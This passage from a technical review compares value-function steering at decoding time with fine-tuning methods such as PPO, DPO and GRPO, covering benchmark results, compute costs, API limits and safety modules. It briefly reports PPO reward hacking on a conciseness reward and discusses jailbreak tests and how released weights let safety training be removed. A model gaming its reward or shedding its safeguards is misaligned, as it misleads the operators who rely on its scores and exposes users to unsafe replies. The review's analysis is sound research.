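| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PPO, DPO, IPO | Little improvement | Much better | Worse |
| Summary quality | IPO | – | Better | Worse |

These results are for equal KL divergence over complete replies, a measure that if anything favours the fine-tuned models.

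Per-token steering helped with length but hardly at all with helpfulness, perhaps because helpfulness is harder to predict. A program can measure length exactly, whereas the learned values for helpfulness matched people's preferences between replies only about 63% of the time. Per-token steering also uses the values at every token, so it is exposed to their errors more often than blockwise selection, which uses them once per block.

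Best-of-K also beat PPO on length at equal divergence. Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-K comes close to the KL-regularised optimum. PPO optimises the same objective, so its lower score suggests that training did not reach the optimum.

In the main comparison, the fine-tuned models generated one reply, while blockwise steering sampled K candidates for every block. Mudgal and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on reply length, in which they also drew K samples from the DPO model and kept the longest. Blockwise CD-Q still did better at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. They conclude that blockwise CD-Q is strictly better than DPO even at a fixed throughput, but this test covers only length.

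For helpfulness, they instead applied both selection methods to the DPO model with K = 4. Choosing blocks with CD-Q and choosing complete replies with best-of-K performed equally well. An operator drawing four samples from a DPO model would therefore gain no quality from the value function on this task, although the user would see the first words sooner.

Combining DPO with steering needed far fewer samples than steering alone. The DPO model in this experiment had moved about 2.5 nats from the base model. Blockwise selection with K = 8 added another 2.5, and the result was about as good as steering the base model alone with K = 32. This follows from the bound on divergence, which for a reply of two blocks is 2.4 nats at K = 8 and 5.0 nats at K = 32. Doubling the divergence through selection alone therefore takes four times as many samples, but fine-tuning can supply the first half of the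 divergence once, during training. The combination also narrowly beat steering alone at higher divergences, even though the value function had not been trained on the DPO model's replies.

### Value augmented sampling against PPO and DPO

Han and colleagues tested VAS on 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. For summaries, they trained separate reward models for attribution (whether the source supports everything in the summary), main ideas and conciseness. GPT-4 then compared VAS's summaries with those from each other method. The table shows the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred VAS's summary.

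| Rival | Attribution | Main ideas | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.1% | 77.0% | 74.9% |
| PPO | 64.8% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| PPO with tree search | 62.2% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.7% | 48.3% | 49.2% |

On attribution and main ideas, VAS also achieved higher learned reward than PPO at equal divergence. On conciseness, PPO achieved higher reward, but GPT-4 preferred VAS's summaries. Han and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking by PPO.

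The GPT-4 comparisons don't hold divergence equal, because Han and colleagues used each method's highest-reward setting. In the comparison with PPO alone, VAS also did about 21 times as much arithmetic per token, because its value network is as large as the base model and scores 20 candidates for every token. The comparison with PPO plus tree search is fairer, since Han and colleagues set the search to use the same compute as VAS. VAS's average share of wins was 57% in that comparison, down from 60% against PPO alone. Sampling about 20 replies from the PPO model and keeping the best would be a simpler way to use the same compute, but they don't report such a test.

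The VAS paper tested at least as many settings for each competing method as for VAS. For PPO on the summarization task, it tested three KL weights at one learning rate.

In the dialogue experiment, VAS beat DPO in 55% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and roughly equalled best-of-128. Han and colleagues trained DPO with one KL weight and three learning rates, then kept the version with the best win rate over the starting model. The DPO model learned from recorded preferences instead of the reward model, so the GPT-4 comparisons are more informative than the reward scores.

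PPO failed on this dataset despite three implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings. The dataset comes from an Anthropic project that trained assistants with RLHF, so reinforcement learning can work on such data. The failure shows how hard PPO can be to get right, but it is weak evidence of how a successful run would compare with VAS.

Han and colleagues also tested tasks outside the training data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations on many subjects, the starting model scored 3.38, DPO 3.91 and VAS 4.29. On multiple-choice medical questions, they compared versions of DPO and VAS with equal win rates in dialogue. Accuracy fell from 33.8% to 31.1% with VAS and to 25.9% with DPO, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

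VAS also did better than PPO when the summaries had to satisfy all three reward models at once. Han and colleagues added its three value functions during decoding. PPO, trained on the sum of the rewards, switched back and forth between the rewards and ended up favouring one. Averaging the weights of three separately trained PPO models also did worse than VAS.

In other tests, fine-tuning outperformed steering. DPO clearly beat the steering method of Rashid and colleagues on a dialogue task, and PPO did far better than ILQL on the chess endgames in LMRL-Gym.

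### The star-graph task

Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap on an artificial planning problem that uses star graphs, in which d paths all begin at a central node. The prompt lists the connections in scrambled order and names the central node and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which branch contains the goal. After that, each node has one onward connection, so the model can look up the next step. In ordinary next-token training, the model is given the correct first node before it predicts the second, so it learns the easy lookup without learning to plan. It then picks a first node at random and follows that branch to its end, so with five paths it reaches the goal 20% of the time.

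Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2 models this habit by training them on 200,000 graphs, then tried to correct it with another 200,000. They used graphs with two, three and five paths.

- REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, sampled paths from the model, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one. Accuracy stayed at 1/d or lower.
- DPO trained on pairs of one correct path and one wrong path from the model. Accuracy fell to 0.
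- RPO, a variant of DPO designed to prevent such a collapse, also stayed at 1/d or lower.
- Q♯ and controlled decoding trained a classifier on the same kind of pairs and used it to steer the unchanged model. Both came close to 100%.

DPO can collapse because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the correct and wrong paths. If training makes the correct path 10 times less likely and the wrong one 1,000 times less likely, the loss improves, but the model writes something other than these two paths most of the time.

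The other two fail even though fine-tuning can express a solution. With five branches, the base model finds the right one 20% of the time, and at η = 0.1 the KL-regularised optimum would find it more than 99.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a transformer has trouble unlearning the shortcut once it has learned it. Steering doesn't require the model to unlearn it. The model still assigns about equal probability to each first node, and the classifier is used to select among them.

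The result shows that steering can succeed where several common training methods fail, but the task suits steering unusually well because all the difficulty is in one token and the base model is never far from the right choice. In a mathematical proof, good and bad steps can be spread over hundreds of tokens, and a value function may not be able to tell them apart until much later. The models are also small, and REINFORCE was tested at only one learning rate, a tenth of that used for the other methods. It might have succeeded with other settings or many more samples per graph.

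The success of controlled decoding also means the task doesn't test Q♯'s soft value, its main advance over that method. On real mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ only with controlled decoding and the unsteered models, not with reinforcement learning. The unsteered models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, so the gains of a few points came on top of earlier fine-tuning.

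### Reasoning models trained with GRPO

Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on mathematics by much more than a few points when the starting model has not already been trained this way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a typical run that used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems. The run had 460 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 128 problems, or about 470,000 attempts in all. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 50%.

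Part of that gain came from a drop in attempts with no valid final answer, from 41% at the start to about 3% later. But accuracy among the valid answers also rose, from roughly 12% to 52%, so the drop can explain only a small part of the improvement.

The median attempt also grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens, so one answer from the trained model takes about as many tokens as seven or eight from the base model. When each model is allowed one answer, the trained model uses several times more compute. In comparisons between steering and fine-tuning, the steered model usually uses more.

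*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) compares steering the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with training it. The steering edits activations by a fixed rule, without a value function. The paper's main proposal, ASE-GRPO, applies such edits during training so that the model tries more varied solutions. In the table, "average" is the share of correct answers over eight attempts, and "any of 8" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

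| Measure | Base | Base, steered | GRPO | GRPO, steered | ASE-GRPO | ASE-GRPO, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: average | 18.74% | 18.86% | 25.47% | 25.81% | 30.34% | 30.85% |
| Maths: any of 8 | 39.31% | 40.09% | 42.50% | 43.13% | 48.85% | 49.09% |
| Other tasks: average | 18.02% | 17.93% | 35.54% | 35.83% | 41.25% | 41.40% |
| Other tasks: any of 8 | 61.16% | 61.51% | 77.45% | 77.29% | 78.98% | 78.44% |

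Steering the base model with fixed activation edits raised its average mathematics score by 0.12 points, while GRPO raised it by 6.73. Training clearly did better here, though the researchers were promoting a training method. The result doesn't show how well a learned value function would have done, which, unlike a fixed edit, reacts to each prefix and learns from the correctness of answers.

*Universal Reasoner* (2025) describes a method that belongs to both camps. It freezes the large model and uses reinforcement learning to train a small module, whose next-token probabilities multiply the large model's:

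π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · π_module(z | s)

The paper proves that, at the KL-regularised optimum, the logarithm of the module's output equals the soft Q-value divided by η, plus a constant that depends only on the prefix. The module therefore learns the same quantity as Q♯, but it learns from the combined model's answers through reinforcement learning, whereas Q♯ learns from the base model's continuations. Training one such module with both methods would separate the effect of the learning algorithm from the effect of leaving the large model unchanged, much as ILQL's test did with AWR.

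### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it choose more reliably among solutions it could already write. If training only reweights the base model's solutions, a good enough value function could in principle do the same by steering the base model during decoding.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%, because in a hundred attempts the base model would nearly always solve the first problem and would solve the second 87% of the time. In this example, training made the model more reliable but reduced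 the range of problems it could solve.

According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), reinforcement learning often improves the first attempt at the expense of results over many attempts. The paper also cites evidence that trained models mostly write solutions that were already very probable under the base model. It therefore asks whether sampling could produce the same gain without a reward or training.

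Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1 and rescales. The result has the same form as the optimum for steering:

π_ref(y | x)^α = π_ref(y | x) · exp( (α − 1) · log π_ref(y | x) )

Power sampling is thus KL-regularised steering at strength α − 1, with the base model's own log-probability as the reward. It favours answers with a high overall probability under the model, which is different from sharpening each token's distribution separately. Suppose a solution can open with A, which has a 40% probability and only one possible ending, or with B, which has a 60% probability and six equally likely endings. At α = 4, power sampling opens with A 98% of the time. Sharpening each token separately with the same exponent opens with A only 16% of the time, because it chooses the opening without accounting for how B's probability is split among six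 endings.

The decoder can't compute these probabilities exactly, for the same reason it can't compute π*. Instead, it generates an answer, regenerates parts of it many times, and accepts or rejects each new version with a probability based mainly on how likely the new and current versions are under the model. This uses much more compute than ordinary sampling.

On mathematics, programming and science questions, power sampling nearly matched GRPO on tasks similar to the training problems and sometimes did better on other tasks. Its answers also stayed more varied over repeated attempts. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main findings and concludes that sampling can recover a substantial part of the gains from training. In its tests, power sampling improved a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model already trained with GRPO less than it improved models without such training,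 as one would expect if GRPO had already done much of the same sharpening.

The gains may also depend on a small number of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) finds that the points where the base model is uncertain are rare and tend to occur close together, and it concentrates the rewriting there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* argues that training adds "a few decisions the base model would not make". In one of its experiments, the base model writes the answer, but the trained model's first choice replaces the next token wherever the two models disagree. Sparse steering works similarly, but it uses a value function rather than a model trained with reinforcement learning to decide what to change.

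The Qwen3 results above are harder to explain as reweighting alone. GRPO raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of eight attempts from 39.3% to 42.5%, and ASE-GRPO raised it to 48.9%. On the other tasks, GRPO raised the share by 16 points. If training had only made existing solutions more reliable, these figures should have risen less than the averages. They did on mathematics, but on the other tasks they rose almost as much as the averages. Eight attempts are too few to be sure, because the base model might catch up after several hundred.

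The dispute is partly about degree. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any trained model is technically a reweighting of its base model. The practical difference is how many samples the base model would need to find the same solution. GRPO can't learn directly from a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, because a group of eight attempts will almost never include a success, and eight equal rewards give no signal. But if practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in a hundred, about 8% of groups will include a success, and GRPO can learn from those groups.

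On problems that the base model almost never solves, a value function fitted once to that model's continuations would probably have no correct solutions to learn from. Q♯ partly avoids this problem by having the steered model write the openings of new training solutions, but the base model still has to finish them. Reinforcement learning therefore has a way to make progress on these problems that this kind of steering lacks.

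## Cost, access and control compared with fine-tuning

An operator pays for fine-tuning before the model goes into use, but pays for steering on every token the model generates. At equal quality, the cheaper choice depends on how much text the operator needs. Steering also requires access that isn't available for many commercial models. With steering, though, the operator can change the goal without retraining the base model.

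### The break-even point

Let C_FT be the cost of fine-tuning, C_V the cost of training a value function, and c the extra cost of steering one token. If replies are equally long either way, the cost of ordinary generation cancels. After N tokens, steering has cost C_V + cN and fine-tuning has cost C_FT. The two are equal at

N* = (C_FT − C_V) / c

Below N* tokens, steering is cheaper.

Suppose the shop uses an 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it takes 100 GPU-hours, training a 1-billion-parameter value function takes 40, and a GPU performs 300 trillion useful operations per second. Training the value function instead saves 60 GPU-hours, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A value function that scores 20 candidates one by one adds 40 billion operations per token, so the break-even point N* is about 1.6 billion tokens, or 8 million replies of 200 tokens. Steering therefore uses less total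 compute for more than two years at 10,000 replies a day, but for only about eight days at a million a day. A network that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass adds only 2 billion operations per token, which raises N* to about 32 billion tokens.

These figures assume that training the value function takes less compute than fine-tuning, which isn't always true. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for steering toward several goals at once and compares its training compute with PPO's. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and two goals, summary quality and factual consistency, PPO took just under 17 GPU-hours. Collecting data and training the value functions took about 19.3 GPU-hours on the same machine, so steering uses more compute in total than PPO, however little text the model generates.

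The result changes if the operator wants several mixes of the two goals. If each PPO run took half of the 17 hours, training a separate model for each of six mixes would take 51 GPU-hours, while the same two value functions cover all six. The saving of about 32 GPU-hours equals the extra compute needed to steer roughly 195 million tokens at the GPU speed assumed above. This break-even point is lower than the shop's because MAVIS runs two value functions of 1.1 billion parameters on 40 candidates each, which adds 176 billion operations per token.

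Failed training runs can cost as much as successful ones, and an operator who had as much trouble with PPO as Han and colleagues did on dialogue would have to pay for every attempt. Value functions also need repeated work. MAVIS, for example, used up to four rounds of data collection and training for one goal.

Evidence from live products would be more informative than these estimates, but the papers on controlled decoding, VAS, MAVIS and value-filtered decoding all report tests on research datasets. Einbinder and colleagues have published an implementation of their filter for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. This makes deployment easier, but it isn't evidence that anyone has deployed the filter.

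### What commercial interfaces expose

A program that steers a model from outside needs the probabilities of several candidate tokens. It also has to add its chosen token to the reply and have the model continue from there. Han and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and claim that their method can adapt models available only through an API. Whether it works with a newer model depends on what the provider's API allows.

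OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists an option to return up to 20 candidate tokens per position with their log-probabilities, but cautions that support for settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report mixed results for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. With reasoning turned off, they could get the log-probability of the chosen token. Requests for two or more candidates worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on several later versions, although one developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. Steering has to compare alternatives, so the chosen token's probability alone isn't enough.

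Users can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. The lowest of the five levels of reasoning effort listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is "low". According to EvoLink, which resells access to models, Astra rejects all requests for log-probabilities. A reseller's guide is weak evidence, but it fits the error message developers saw on other OpenAI models, that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

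Google's newer models may have the same restriction. A developer called J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but the two newer models did not, through either of Google's interfaces.

Anthropic's *Messages* reference lists settings alphabetically, and there is none for log probabilities between "inference-geo" and "metadata". Some models also can't continue a partial reply, a feature Anthropic calls prefill, and Anthropic warns that these models return an error if a request uses it. According to a changelog entry from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill.

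Han and colleagues' claim was therefore correct for GPT-3.5 and may still hold for some current models, but it doesn't hold for closed models in general. Even where an interface allows steering, it can be expensive. If the program makes one request per token, a 200-token reply to a 500-token prompt takes 200 requests. Each request includes the prompt and everything written so far, for a total of about 120,000 input tokens before any discount for cached text.

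Best-of-K chooses among complete replies using only their text, so it still works with closed models. OpenAI notes that newer models reject the setting for generating several replies in one request, so getting K replies from them takes K separate requests. An operator can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service. With open weights, an operator can use either approach.

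### Does the value function need the same tokenizer?

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. A network that scores the whole vocabulary at once must use the same tokenizer as the base model, because each of the network's outputs corresponds to one vocabulary entry. Carleton and colleagues list a shared tokenizer as the only compatibility requirement for MAVIS.

A network that scores one extended prefix at a time can avoid this requirement. The program converts the prefix and candidate back to text, then retokenizes it with the value function's tokenizer. Han and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter value function improved GPT-3.5's use of a search tool, even though it came from the Pythia family, whose tokenizer differs from those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Another value function of the same size steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which won 68% of dialogue comparisons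 against its unsteered version.

Converting has drawbacks. A candidate may be only part of a word, such as "aw" in "awful", and the value function's training data may contain few texts that stop there. Adding a few letters can also change how the tokenizer splits the end of the prefix, so the program has to recompute some of what it stored.

### Changing the goal

With one value function per goal, an operator can combine them during generation:

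log π(z | s) = log π_ref(z | s) + Σ_i λ_i · V_i(s followed by z) + constant

Here V_i is the value function for goal i, and λ_i is the strength of steering towards it. To personalise replies, the shop stores a short list of strengths for each customer. Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin a reply with "Dear" or "Hey". "Dear" has a value of 0.9 for formality and 0.4 for friendliness, while "Hey" has 0.1 and 0.8. A customer with a strength of 3 for formality and 0 for friendliness gets "Dear" 92% of the time. A customer with the strengths reversed gets "Hey" 77% of the time. Both customers use the same base model, and the shop can add a goal later by training one more value function.

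When Han and colleagues raised the strength of a value function for brevity on Llama 2, the average number of words per reply fell steadily. On their formality scale, a paragraph about data compression began with jokes at the informal end and became a technical description at the formal end.

Mudgal and colleagues steered blocks of text towards helpfulness and harmlessness, which also made replies longer. When they added a length reward with a negative weight, replies returned to about their original length but won fewer comparisons with the base model's replies. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from length, either because longer replies were more useful or because the judge preferred them. PPO, DPO and IPO would have needed a new training run for each mix of the two rewards.

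Adding value functions together is exact if each one predicts the plain average of its reward, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Adding soft values is not exact. Suppose opening A leads half the time to a reply that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and half the time to one with the reverse scores, while opening B always leads to a reply that scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the combined reward is always 0.5 after A and 0.6 after B, so B is better. At η = 0.1, however, A's soft value is 0.93 for each goal and B's is 0.6, so adding the soft values favours A. This happens because each soft value is calculated as if later steering will aim only at that one goal, which can't be true for both goals in the same reply.

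Plain averages are also flawed, because they are calculated as if steering stops after the current token. An operator who combines goals therefore has to accept one of the two errors or train a value function for that particular mix.

### MAVIS against fine-tuning for several goals

MAVIS trains its value functions in rounds. In the first round, the base model's replies to each prompt branch at random points, producing up to 64 complete replies. The value of a partial reply is the average reward of the complete replies that continue from it, which is less noisy than a single label. Later rounds repeat this with the steered model. The first round's replies can be reused for every goal, because only their scores change.

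Carleton and colleagues prove that, with exact values, each round improves the policy or leaves it unchanged. The proof requires the values to subtract the full KL penalty, η per unit of divergence. The theorem doesn't cover the method as they ran it, because they subtracted less in their experiments. For helpfulness on the 7-billion-parameter model, the last round used a penalty of 0.02, while η was 0.1.

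They compared MAVIS with several ways of fine-tuning for more than one goal:

- Multi-objective RLHF trains a separate PPO model for each mix of rewards.
- Rewarded Soups trains one PPO model per goal and averages their weights.
- Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) also trains one PPO model per goal, but combines their next-token probabilities during generation.
- Multi-Objective Online DPO (MOODPO) trains a single model to follow a mix stated in the prompt.

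Measured by learned reward, MAVIS gave better trade-offs between goals than Rewarded Soups and MOD, and it matched or beat the separately trained PPO models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until MAVIS scored higher than the fine-tuned models on the test prompts at similar or lower divergence. Its lead on those prompts is therefore partly a result of how they decided when to stop training.

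The judge's preferences are more useful because the stopping rule didn't depend on them. The table shows how often the judge, a large open model called Qwen 2.5 72B, preferred MAVIS when helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight.

| Rival | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| MOD | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Rewarded Soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| MOODPO | 35.5% | 62% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, judged in both orders, so its standard error could be as high as 5 percentage points. MAVIS clearly beat Rewarded Soups and clearly lost to MOODPO on the smaller model. However, MOODPO responded much less to changes in the requested mix of goals, which matters to an operator who wants to offer many mixes. MAVIS won 52% of comparisons against PARM, the steering method with one reward model for all goals, but that margin is too small to show which method is better.

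Value functions are better suited than averaged weights to serving many users at once. Rewarded Soups needs a different set of weights for each mix of goals, so it can't process requests from users with different preferences in one batch. MAVIS can, but it has to run a separate value function for each goal. To reduce this computation, Carleton and colleagues trained one network to reproduce the outputs of three value functions. The combined network still beat Rewarded Soups on total reward in five of the six mixes they tried.

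The weights also need tuning. Rewards come on different scales, so Carleton and colleagues doubled one to bring its range closer to the other's. For harmlessness and humour on the 7-billion-parameter model, they lowered the overall steering strength from 13 to 8 as they shifted the mix towards harmlessness. Changing the goal doesn't require retraining the base model, but the operator still has to check each new setting.

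### Changing the base model

When operators replace the base model, they usually have to repeat the fine-tuning, but they may be able to reuse a value function. Mudgal and colleagues trained theirs for PaLM 2-XXS, then used it without further training to steer PaLM 2-S for the length reward and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, blockwise selection did about as well as best-of-K on the new model.

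Both tests stayed within one model family. A value function transfers to a new model if that model's continuations differ in reward in roughly the same way as the old model's. This is plausible for length or politeness, but less likely for tasks that depend on ability. Suppose a small model solves a problem 40% of the time when it starts with small cases and 10% of the time when it starts with a proof by induction. A larger model succeeds 50% of the time with small cases and 90% with induction, and it uses each approach half the time, so its overall success rate is 70%. Steering the larger model with the small model's values at λ = 5 makes it start with small cases 82% of the time, which lowers its success rate to 57%.

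Some value functions can't transfer to a new base model. Einbinder and colleagues' filter, for example, reads the base model's hidden state, so it works only with the model it was trained on. For other designs, the operator can test whether the value function fits the new model by running Han and colleagues' rollout check on that model's partial replies.

### Safety in a module or in the weights

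A separate safety module is easier to inspect and change than a fine-tuned model. The operator can record the predicted chance of a safe reply after each token and see where it dropped. The operator can also raise the threshold if too many unsafe replies get through, or switch off a faulty new version of the module without changing the language model. Einbinder and colleagues say fine-tuning is expensive, can reduce general abilities, and has to be redone whenever the goal or base model changes.

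However, the module protects users only where the operator runs it. If the shop connects it to the website's chat but forgets the email assistant, email customers get unsteered replies. If a developer releases the base model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the module, even if the developer includes it.

Fine-tuned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, but further training can remove it. In the jailbreak tests in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, the Llama 3 8B model without its safety training gave unsafe replies far more often than the standard version. Steering restored most of the lost safety, but someone who removed the safety training on purpose would have no reason to run the value function. Einbinder and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning may also weaken existing alignment by accident, through catastrophic forgetting.

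An operator who controls the whole service can use both fine-tuning and a learned value function as protections. If the model's weights are released, only the protection from fine-tuning comes with them by default, and a determined recipient can undo it.

### Moving steering into the weights

An operator can also use steering to develop a behaviour and then train the model to reproduce it, which is a form of distillation. The steered model answers a large set of prompts, and the base model trains on the answers. It can learn from the chosen tokens alone or from the full steered distribution at each step. In the shop example, the chosen token after "That is" might be "not", while the full distribution also gives "awful" a nearly equal probability and "your" a low one. After training, the operator no longer needs the value function.

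Training the model on its own steered replies can quickly save more compute than it uses. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the one-by-one value function from the break-even example, generating 100,000 steered replies of 200 tokens takes about one GPU-hour. One training pass over them takes about another, at 6 operations per parameter per token. Removing the value function then saves 40 billion operations per token, which makes up for those two GPU-hours after about 52 million tokens, or 260,000 replies. Real systems run less efficiently and may need more examples, but the compute required is small compared with the 100 GPU-hours assumed for fine-tuning from scratch.

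Distillation fixes one goal and one steering strength in the weights, and may lose some quality. Snell and colleagues got better scores from steering than from training the same values into the weights. Berdoz and colleagues had more success with preference training on steered replies.

A value function can also guide reinforcement learning. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that learning a value function during RLHF is redundant, because no new human preferences arrive after the reward model is trained. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), first trains a value model on the reward model's preference data, then freezes it and uses it to judge partial answers during reinforcement learning. They report that DVPO matched or beat leading RLHF methods on MT-Bench, Alpaca-Eval and Arena-Hard, three tests of general assistance.

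Freezing the value model removes one source of instability, because the language model no longer learns from scores whose source changes during training. But the argument that no information is lost applies only to the human preferences. The language model's behaviour changes as it learns, and a value function is supposed to predict what that model will write next. Suppose the shop's model handles 40% of refund requests well at the start of training and 90% near the end. A frozen value model that learned from early replies would still rate the opening of a refund reply at 0.4, and could push the language model away from a task it now does well.
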